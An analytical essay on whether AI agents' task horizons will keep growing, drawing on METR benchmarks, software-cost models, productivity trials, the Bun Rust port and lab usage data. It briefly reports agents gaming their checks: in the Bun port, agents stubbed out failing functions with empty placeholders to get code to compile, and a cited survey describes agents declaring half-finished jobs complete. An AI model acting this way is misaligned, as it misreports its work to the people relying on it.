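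The experiment suggests that the tendency for errors to accumulate isn't fixed. In early 2024, models made more mistakes the longer they worked, and bigger models had the same weakness, so a forecaster could have concluded that horizons would soon stop growing. A change in how developers trained models then removed the weakness, at least on this task. This may partly explain why horizons grew faster after reasoning models appeared, though Sinha and colleagues did not test the connection.

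### Large projects

The other argument for extra difficulty comes from *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986). Brooks separated the accidental difficulties of software, such as writing a design out in a programming language, from the essential difficulty of working out the design, and argued that the essential difficulty grows much faster than the program. Programmers turn repeated parts into a single shared routine, so a program grows mostly by gaining new and different parts, which interact. It also becomes harder for anyone to understand the program as a whole or find all the loose ends, and newcomers have so much to learn that losing experienced staff can be disastrous.

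Brooks also blamed this complexity for poor communication within teams, which leads to flaws, delays and higher costs. This problem could grow much faster than the team, because n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950.

Companies avoid most of these connections by dividing people into teams. If the 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, they have 495 pairs to maintain, 11 times as many as a single team of ten. The drawback is that most people no longer know what most others are doing.

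Records of actual projects suggest a much smaller penalty than the number of pairs does. Barry Boehm's Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO), as course slides from RIT present it, estimates effort from the size of the finished program:

effort in staff-months = a × (thousands of lines of code)^b

Boehm derived the constants from past projects. The exponent b is 1.05 for small, stable projects with little innovation, 1.12 for medium-sized ones and 1.20 for the most demanding kind, which he called embedded. Ten times as much code therefore takes about 11, 13 or 16 times as much effort, respectively. An embedded project would take 57 staff-months at 10,000 lines and 904 at 100,000.

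*Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, the paper on the revised model, made the exponent on program size depend on the project. According to the *COCOMO Quick Reference*, the exponent starts at 0.91 and rises with poor ratings for how familiar the kind of project is, how flexible the requirements are, how well the team has dealt with the main risks, how well people work together, and how mature the organisation's methods are. The listed ratings give exponents from 0.97 at best to 1.23 at worst. Effort per line therefore rises with program size on the worst-rated projects but falls slightly on the best-rated ones.

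Such formulas describe how much work a big project takes, but they give little indication of whether the work is of a different kind. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, on the blog Second Thoughts, software engineer Steve Newman argues that it is. He compares two projects that he helped to lead. The first was Writely, which became Google Docs. Three people built an early version in about four months of 2005, or one person-year of work. The programming was difficult, but they could keep the whole system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they came up without worrying about long-term consequences.

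The second was Scalyr, a system for searching huge volumes of computer logs, which took dozens of engineers ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. It ran on thousands of servers, so the engineers could not have kept up by fixing faults one by one. They had to recognise patterns across months of incidents and find a change that would prevent a category of faults. When the company's largest customer left, the leaders spent months deciding what the company's real advantage was, then years rebuilding the system around it. Newman thinks his 2005 self could not have done this, and that the habits that worked on Writely would often have got in the way.

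He compares only two projects, and they differed in more than size. The second, Scalyr, was a business that had to survive for a decade, while he considers the first only up to the release of its early version. Much of Scalyr's difficulty might have come from keeping a product running for paying customers, which can be just as hard for a small team. Still, his examples show that some parts of software work rarely come up in a project of a few months, so any test of that length would miss them.

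Newman's own forecast is less sceptical than his argument might suggest, because he extended METR's line at its existing slope and rejected only the idea that it would bend upwards. In late 2025 he started from a two-hour horizon and counted about 16 doublings to 100 person-years, which he thinks AI must reach before it can fully automate software engineering. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach that horizon in early 2035, and he allowed a few more years for reliability. At four months, it would get there in the early 2030s. The same calculation today, starting from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week and doubling every 3.6 months, reaches 100 person-years in mid-2030.

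Some kinds of work can be done in smaller projects. A reader who does research on language models told Newman that the average project in that field lasts three or four months, and that by 2028 AI could automate medium-sized ones, in which two or three people work for three to six months. Such a project takes 1,000 to 3,000 hours of human time. On the same trend, AI would reach that length between early and mid-2028, though still with only a 50% success rate. If the reader is right, software engineering could take longer to automate than AI research.

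### What human time already includes

The human time spent on a large project already includes the extra effort that its size requires, such as hours lost to meetings, misunderstandings and rework. If a program has ten times as much code and takes 16 times as much effort, METR's method would rate it as 16 times as long. Compared with effort that grows in proportion to code, that adds about two-thirds of a doubling, which delays a forecast by less than three months at the current pace. A forecaster who measures a project in person-years and then adds a penalty for the inefficiency of large projects counts that inefficiency twice.

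Extra difficulty can therefore slow the trend only if difficulty for AI rises faster than human time, and does so more steeply on tasks longer than those METR has measured. Suppose difficulty for AI has always grown with the square of human time, so that a task twice as long is four times as hard. AI's ability would have to quadruple for the horizon to double. METR's measured doubling time would already reflect this, so the horizon would keep doubling at the same pace as long as ability kept growing at the same rate. Zhao's finding, if it holds up, would not by itself be a reason to expect a slowdown.

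Large projects could even be easier for AI than their human time suggests, because that time includes coordination. If a team spends hundreds of person-hours explaining things to colleagues, an agent that does the whole project alone can skip that work. Copies of one model working in parallel would still need to coordinate, since each would have only the information from its own part of the work. Nobody knows how these effects balance out, because METR's times come from people working alone. Extending its scale to 100 person-years treats a large team's work as one very long task for one person.

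Still, the penalty could get steeper somewhere between a day and a year. One reason is that an agent can lack the context people build up as they work. An engineer who finishes one part of a project understands the rest slightly better, and Newman describes small insights adding up until they change the whole approach. People therefore get faster as a long project goes on, which reduces the human time it takes. An agent that loses its memory after each part does not speed up in this way, so the project is harder for it than the human time suggests. This matters less on METR's tasks, because they are self-contained and the people doing them are also newcomers.

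*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents doing long tasks, describes agents that lose track of an earlier decision, drift from the original goal or declare a half-finished job complete. It points out that enlarging a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is not the same as giving it a memory that lasts from one session to the next. The same model can finish longer tasks with a better harness, the software around the model, so engineers could solve the problem of missing context without waiting for better models.

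Late feedback is a harder problem to fix. In a one-hour task, a failed test reveals a mistake within minutes. On a year-long project, it may take months for anyone to discover that users don't want a feature or that a database can't cope with the load. Late feedback also makes training harder. A pass or a fail carries the same small amount of information after an hour's work as after a month's, but after a month it is much less clear which of thousands of actions caused a failure. Chen and colleagues found this problem in both training and evaluation, and researchers in both areas have responded by scoring individual steps. That helps if they can tell a good step from a bad one at the time, which is difficult for early design decisions.

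Design decisions also constrain later work. Suppose an agent stores every customer's data in a format that makes one feature easy. All the tests pass, but 50 later features have to work around the format, and each takes a little longer than it should. No step contains a fatal error, so the p^n model would not account for the delay. Brooks also says that all successful software gets changed, because users find new purposes for it and the machines it runs on are replaced. A task that ends when the tests pass cannot be used to check whether the design could have accommodated such changes. AI could reduce the problem by making code easier to rewrite, although a rewrite becomes riskier once customers depend on the old behaviour.

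### Whether the skills carry over

Those who expect faster progress reply that long projects need the same few skills over and over. Newman quotes an unpublished forecast whose author argues that an AI that can break down a hard problem, plan, and notice and correct its own mistakes will move through longer horizons "very quickly". On this view, going from one hour to two might take a lot of research, but going from one month to two would take hardly any.

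Error correction could matter a great deal in long projects. If an agent gets each stage of a 100-stage project right 90% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, its chance of completing the project is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. If it notices nine out of ten of its failures and redoes those stages until it either succeeds or makes a mistake it doesn't notice, about 1.1% of stages end with a hidden mistake. Its chance of completing the project then rises to about 33%, even though it still gets only 90% of attempts right.

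In the same calculation, the chance of success drops back to about 0.002% with 1,000 stages. Correcting mistakes multiplies the length of project an agent can manage, but does not make it unlimited unless the agent notices practically every mistake. The argument about long projects therefore depends on whether hidden mistakes become more common as projects grow. They might not, if tests and careful review work as well on a large system as on a small one. But if late feedback and binding design decisions matter as much as Newman's examples suggest, longer projects will contain a larger share of mistakes that nobody can notice in time.

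The evidence from AI so far is mixed. The reasoning models that ignored their own wrong answers showed a general skill that helped at every length tested. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, which shows that a task can get much longer without becoming much harder. However, Hamilton found no sign that newer models were approaching the human pattern of rarely failing late in a task. Zhao's proof means that the shape of the curve may not measure error correction, but if it does, Hamilton's result is a serious objection to the idea that AI is learning to correct itself.

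Newman replies that people don't automatically carry these skills over to large projects. He could already plan and fix mistakes in 2005, but he still needed years of work on large systems before he could lead one. However, AI doesn't have to learn in the same order or at the same speed. A person can lead only a few large projects in a lifetime, while developers could in principle train a model on thousands, if they could find enough and judge the results without waiting years.

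Both views fit the data up to 30 hours. Most likely, general skills will carry AI some way past the task lengths it has trained on, but projects lasting years will still contain problems it has not met. The trend could then continue, speed up for a while or slow down. Zhao suggests an experiment that would help, in which agents repeatedly attempt the same task cut off at several lengths, and researchers deliberately insert mistakes to see whether the agents recover. Researchers could do this with a real software project, stopping it after an hour, a day, a week and a month of human work. If success fell more steeply between the week and the month than between the hour and the day, the project's difficulty for AI would be growing faster than the human time it takes.

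## Tests of AI on realistic software work

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most real software work, and a program usually checks whether the result is correct. Researchers have tested how well AI does when the work is messier or the grading is stricter.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of messiness within METR's own suite. They scored each task, except the very short ones, by counting how many of 16 factors that make real work messy applied to it. The factors included the possibility of an irreversible mistake, surroundings that changed while the agent worked, limited resources, and a need to seek out information.

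Models did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length would suggest, and each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly 8%. But progress over time was similar on the messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Within this range of messiness, models seem to reach a given success rate later on messier tasks but improve at a similar pace.

The tasks covered only a narrow range of messiness, however. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Applying their finding to real projects therefore means extrapolating to messier tasks as well as longer ones.

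### Code that passes the tests

Most coding benchmarks accept any solution that passes automatic tests. The maintainers of a real project also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, give or take 19 percentage points. When METR reviewed some of the code by hand, none of it was ready to merge into the project. Typical problems were missing tests, bad formatting and poor code quality.

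METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger comparison with better controls. Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The code came from five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change.

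Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. On average, a model's score was 24 points lower under human review than under automatic grading.

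Some rejections were about style, such as verbose code. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or did not fix the problem even though it passed the tests. Anthropic's later models made fewer serious errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

It is unclear whether the gap between automatic scores and scores under human review is growing. Scores under human review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

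The comparison was unfair to AI in that the agents had a single attempt, while a human contributor can revise code after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. However, it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI. Models released since Sonnet 4.5 may do much better.

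In a forecast, judging code more strictly has much the same effect as making tasks longer. If an agent passes the tests on half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, and maintainers accept half of the code that passes, its success rate by their standard is 25%. On METR's curve, with β at 0.6, making tasks about 3.6 times as long would also reduce success from 50% to 25%. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would make up that loss in about seven months, provided that code quality keeps improving too. If maintainers always rejected half of the code that passed, no model could score above 50% by their standard.

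Some newer benchmarks use the maintainers' standard from the start. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one for which more than 20 open-source maintainers defined what counts as mergeable in their own projects, spending about 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each submission gets a score against a weighted list of criteria, but scores zero if it fails any essential one. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that even the most capable models struggle with the benchmark.

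### Developers with and without AI

METR's best-known test of real work measured how much AI helps people, not what it can do alone. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers chose the tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

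The slowdown surprised many experts, because the best models of the time could already fix 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. A forecaster who relied on those scores would have wrongly predicted that AI would speed up the work. But the developers already knew their projects very well, so they may have had less to gain than most programmers. The confidence interval also runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown may have been very small.

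METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten developers from the original trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
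| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, criticises posts that present the second row as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks are missing.

Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer has one such task and seven others that take 5 hours either way, AI reduces the total from 55 hours to 37, a saving of about a third. If the developer leaves out that one task, the experiment finds no saving.

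The experiment had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to take part. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Some developers started unrelated work while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

METR thinks these problems probably made AI look less helpful than it was. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on context, compared with about 6% overall. It reached a combined estimate of 20% by deliberately using assumptions that favoured a large effect.

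The original trial is therefore good evidence that benchmark scores overstated AI's usefulness to experienced developers in early 2025, but it is weak evidence of AI's usefulness today. The trial is also getting harder to repeat, because the developers who rely most on AI are the least willing to work without it.

### Rebuilding whole programs

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether AI can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include command-line utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression and biology. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access. To pass, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent never sees about a third of these tests while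 it works.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led at the benchmark's release in July 2026, with 56%, and that every model failed the most complex programs. Progress had been quick. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. (Epoch AI now keeps a leaderboard that leaves out the small programs and allows more computation per attempt, so its scores are not comparable with these.)

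Opus 4.7 also rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch calls this nearly perfect, although its rules count only a full score as a solution.

On METR's curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete a two-week task about 20% of the time and a 17-week task about 4% of the time. One near-success can't refute those figures, and programs like gotree may well be easier than most tasks of their length, because the agent can run the original whenever it is unsure what its own program should do. It never has to ask a user, or find out months later that it built the wrong thing. The human time is also only an estimate.

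MirrorCode still requires more than translation, because the agent has to work out a structure for the whole program, which Brooks considered part of the essential difficulty of software. Memory may have helped, since the programs are open-source and models have probably seen their code in training. But Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised, so memory is unlikely to be the main explanation for their success.

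Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, moved closer to commercial work by testing whether a model could build a whole software product. They extended SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of 20 long tasks. Five of its tasks ask for a clone of an existing product, so the model still doesn't have to make the difficult decision of what to build.

### Research without a known answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents tasks with no original to copy. They took one research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had an agent write its own paper on each question. The questions were about controlling the personas that language models adopt and detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle.

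The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The researchers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in detail. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the researchers' papers were not yet public. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and full web access.

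The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

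The original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other discarded six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it sought could work. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

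Neither agent ran out of time, and both spent less than half of their budget for model use. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, in case the first harness had caused the poor result. The new agent improved on the first by using a real dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and still made no original contribution.

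Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation. They also don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving a known metric, which agents already do well.

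Both rejections are consistent with METR's trend. If one of these questions would take a person two working months, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have about a 7% chance of success on METR's curve, so two failures would be the most likely result. The reasons for failure are more informative. An agent that stops looking for better ideas with 110 hours left needs better judgment about when a result is good enough, and doesn't obviously need a longer time horizon. Progress on tasks that a program can check may not provide that judgment.

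### The Bun port

The strongest example on the other side is a far larger project, Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Bun was written mostly in the programming language Zig and had crashes and memory leaks, many of which the compiler for another language, Rust, would have caught. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate the whole program into Rust.

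Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the port at once, and 11 days after the start he merged a version that passed the full test suite on every supported platform. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The table compares the port with gotree and the two research questions.

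| | Research questions | gotree | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated human time | Months | 2 to 17 weeks | 3 engineers for about a year |
| What the AI had to work from | A question and the existing literature | A program it could run, documentation and example tests | The full source code and test suite |
| Human help | Very little | None | One engineer supervising |
| Cost of model use | Up to $3,000 each | $251 | About $165,000 |
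| Result | Two rejections | 2,000 of 2,001 tests passed | In use, with 19 known regressions, all since fixed |

Three engineers working for a year would put in about 6,000 hours. On METR's curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have less than a 1% chance of completing a single task of that length. But Bun was not a single task in METR's sense, because the work could be divided among its 1,448 Zig files. That comes to about four hours per file, well within the horizon of the best models. The files depended on one another, which later produced about 16,000 compiler errors, but Sumner could divide those among the agents too.

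The work on Bun could be divided this way because the design already existed. Sumner chose a nearly mechanical translation that kept the program's architecture, so the agents rarely had to make early design decisions that can cause trouble months later. They also got feedback quickly. The compiler listed errors in the new code, and Bun's tests, which make over a million checks, worked equally well on the Rust version because they were written in a third language. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

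Sumner used AI reviewers, as did Kirgis and colleagues, but with very different results. Sumner had two reviewers, separate from the agent that wrote the code, look for bugs in each change. When one found that the Rust code would free the same memory twice, the bug needed only a small correction. In the work by Kirgis and colleagues, when a reviewer reported that a research agent's experiment proved little, the agent had to invent a better one. More feedback may therefore be enough for a port but not for research.

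The port also depended on Sumner's supervision. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tested the process on three files before applying it to the rest. Within minutes of the full run starting, agents were interfering with one another's work by using version control carelessly. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He corrected these problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself. The port is therefore better evidence of what one expert can do with AI than of what AI would do alone.

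Most of these details come from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, the owner of both Bun and Claude. There is some outside evidence that the new version works in practice. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which suggests the port is running on a very large number of computers.

The test suite, though very large, missed the 19 regressions. Many came from code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Rust removed a necessary step from the released version but kept it in the version developers use for debugging. The port also fixed old bugs, and Sumner counts 128 that occur in the last Zig release but not in the new version.

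A faithful translation keeps any weaknesses in the original design. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) recalls that when Sumner took up Zig about five years ago, he often attempted problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". Sumner plans to make the new code more like ordinary Rust over time. An agent can use the tests to check whether those changes break anything, but it can't learn from the Zig code what the better design should be.

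## What AI completes inside laboratories and software firms

Bun was a single project, and it suited AI unusually well. OpenAI's internal records cover the everyday tasks that its researchers give to coding agents. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

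That is a large improvement in seven months, but in October agents still failed most tasks of either length. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true because a person can correct the system as it works. At that time, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

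### How OpenAI estimated success

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify records of researchers' sessions. The classifier judged whether the coding agent had succeeded and estimated how long each task would have taken a person, but nobody timed people doing the same tasks. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish, and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The September success rates include tasks in which a person stepped in, while the November figures cover only agents working alone. OpenAI also updated its method between the reports, so the two sets of figures don't form one series.

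Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make the reported success rate much too high or too low. If the classifier can't judge 40 of 100 tasks, and agents succeeded on 28 of the other 60, the reported rate would be 47%, but the true rate could be anything from 28% to 68%.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also rough. METR's own researchers were sometimes far off when they guessed the length of a task, and an AI classifier may be more or less accurate than they were.

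Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The first three rows are broad categories, and the rest are specific tasks.

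| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Task length may explain part of this spread, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing serving code. But agents also seem to do best on work that is mostly reading and reporting, and worst when they have to build something that other systems depend on.

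OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on the agents despite these failure rates. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power. The trades were hypothetical, so the exact percentages mean little, but the answers strongly suggest that staff find the agents useful.

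Most of the ideas still come from people. According to iXBT's article, post-training and safety staff credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training staff had developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one of them said that Codex had suggested important ones. Staff still considered themselves better than AI at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and writing, though one of them was not at all sure this would stay true for long.

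### A gap of thirty to forty times

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares these records with METR's chart. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. OpenAI's uncorrected data give a shorter time, but he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and he gets about nine minutes for its agents.

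He then estimates what METR's benchmark would give for the same companies' models by converting ECI scores into 80% horizons. The result is about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long as Google's. Nine hours is plausible as a benchmark result, because if GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a working week, its 80% horizon should be about a fifth of that, or eight hours.

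The benchmark and the office records differ greatly, but they measure time in different ways. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) specifies that METR's human times are those of skilled newcomers, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code and has probably done similar work before. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as METR's contractors did, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours.

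Naam allows for this difference with a factor of up to ten, which he considers far too small to explain the gap. After a tenfold correction, OpenAI's gap is still a factor of a little over three. With METR's full range of corrections, it is between two and seven, or one to three doublings. The correction is valid only if OpenAI's classifier was estimating an insider's time, not a capable newcomer's. Otherwise, the whole gap remains.

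The 80% standard also makes the gap look larger, because it is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of requests fail whatever the agent does, perhaps because the researcher left out a necessary detail. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest. On METR's curve, with β at 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon from a fifth of the original 50% horizon to about a twenty-fifth, but shortens the 50% horizon by only a third. Naam's correction is meant to remove such failures at OpenAI, and he reports that uncertainty about its size does not change his conclusions much. His Google figure seems to include no such correction.

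Errors in the estimated lengths have a similar effect. If the classifier labels some two-hour tasks as 15-minute ones, agents will fail more of the "15-minute" tasks, and the 80% horizon will come out too short.

A comparison at 50% success avoids most of these problems. One can fit METR's formula to OpenAI's two published success rates for each month by treating each band of task lengths as a single task with a length near the middle of the band.

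| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

(The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by coincidence, since his includes a correction and this one does not.)

At 50% success, a benchmark horizon of a working week is about 18 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's records. That ratio is at the top of METR's range for how much longer newcomers take than insiders, so the difference in who does the timing could in principle explain the whole gap. The 50% figures are much more reliable than the 80% ones. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would have changed by only eight minutes, but the 80% horizon would have risen from 16 minutes to 28. The success rates come from tasks of two hours or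 more, and 16 minutes is far outside that range.

The choice of tasks could bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers presumably avoid giving agents work they expect the agents to botch, which raises the success rate. They may also bundle easy steps into larger requests, or do quick jobs themselves unless the jobs are puzzling, so the short tasks in the records could be hard for their length. METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, which favour the agent. Most real software work includes documentation, whose quality is hard to test automatically. METR (2025) offered this difference as a partial explanation for an earlier mismatch between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon and METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down.

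Naam's figures are good evidence that nobody should expect agents to reliably do as many hours of a specialist's work as METR's chart shows. But they don't show that the benchmark overstates ability by a factor of 33, since a good part of that factor probably comes from the units and the choice of 80%.

### Whether real work is falling behind

Naam's more serious claim is about pace, since a fixed gap would only delay a forecast. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he read the trend on OpenAI's research tasks from January to July as flat, though OpenAI described success rates over those months as generally increasing.

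The November report is strong evidence against a flat trend, at least for longer tasks. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled. Most of the improvement may have come after July, in which case Naam was right about the months he had seen but wrong about where the trend was going. By November he was making a narrower claim, that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

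That narrower claim has some support. In the calculation above, the 80% horizon barely grew, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. METR's latest benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so over the same seven months it would have pulled ahead of OpenAI's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5, which is well within the error of such rough data. At 80% success, it would have pulled ahead by a factor of three.

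Agents may be getting better at long tasks without getting more dependable on short ones, which would matter a great deal for work that people want to hand over without checking. But a persistent failure rate on short tasks could also come from the requests, since a better model won't help when the researcher has described the task wrongly.

The mix of tasks also changed. OpenAI noted in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work, and warned in November that the success rates depend on which tasks people delegate. If a researcher responds to a better model by giving it harder two-hour tasks, the measured success rate will rise more slowly than the model's ability. The researcher may also learn what agents are good at and stop delegating other tasks, which would make the success rate rise faster. Giving each new model the same sample of real tasks from early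 2026 would separate improvements in the models from changes in the tasks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR found a much faster pace at Anthropic, but it was measuring something else. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had access to Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's progress on the company's version of the Epoch index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

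METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks was also about double, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. It also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

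METR's estimate also depends on models that outsiders have not used. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-times speed-up in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer internal models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this share is very uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI would account for about 70 percentage points of Anthropic's 90% increase over its old pace, and everything else for about 20. Researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

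This helps to explain how AI could speed up research while still failing half of the tasks it gets. If a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes, and the researcher does the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails, then an agent with the 23% success rate that OpenAI measured in March saves 21 minutes on average. At October's 46%, it saves 63 minutes, three times as much, although it still fails more often than it succeeds. Naam's 80% standard is relevant to work that nobody checks, but it is a poor measure of how much a supervised agent is worth.

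### How much faster the researchers must be working

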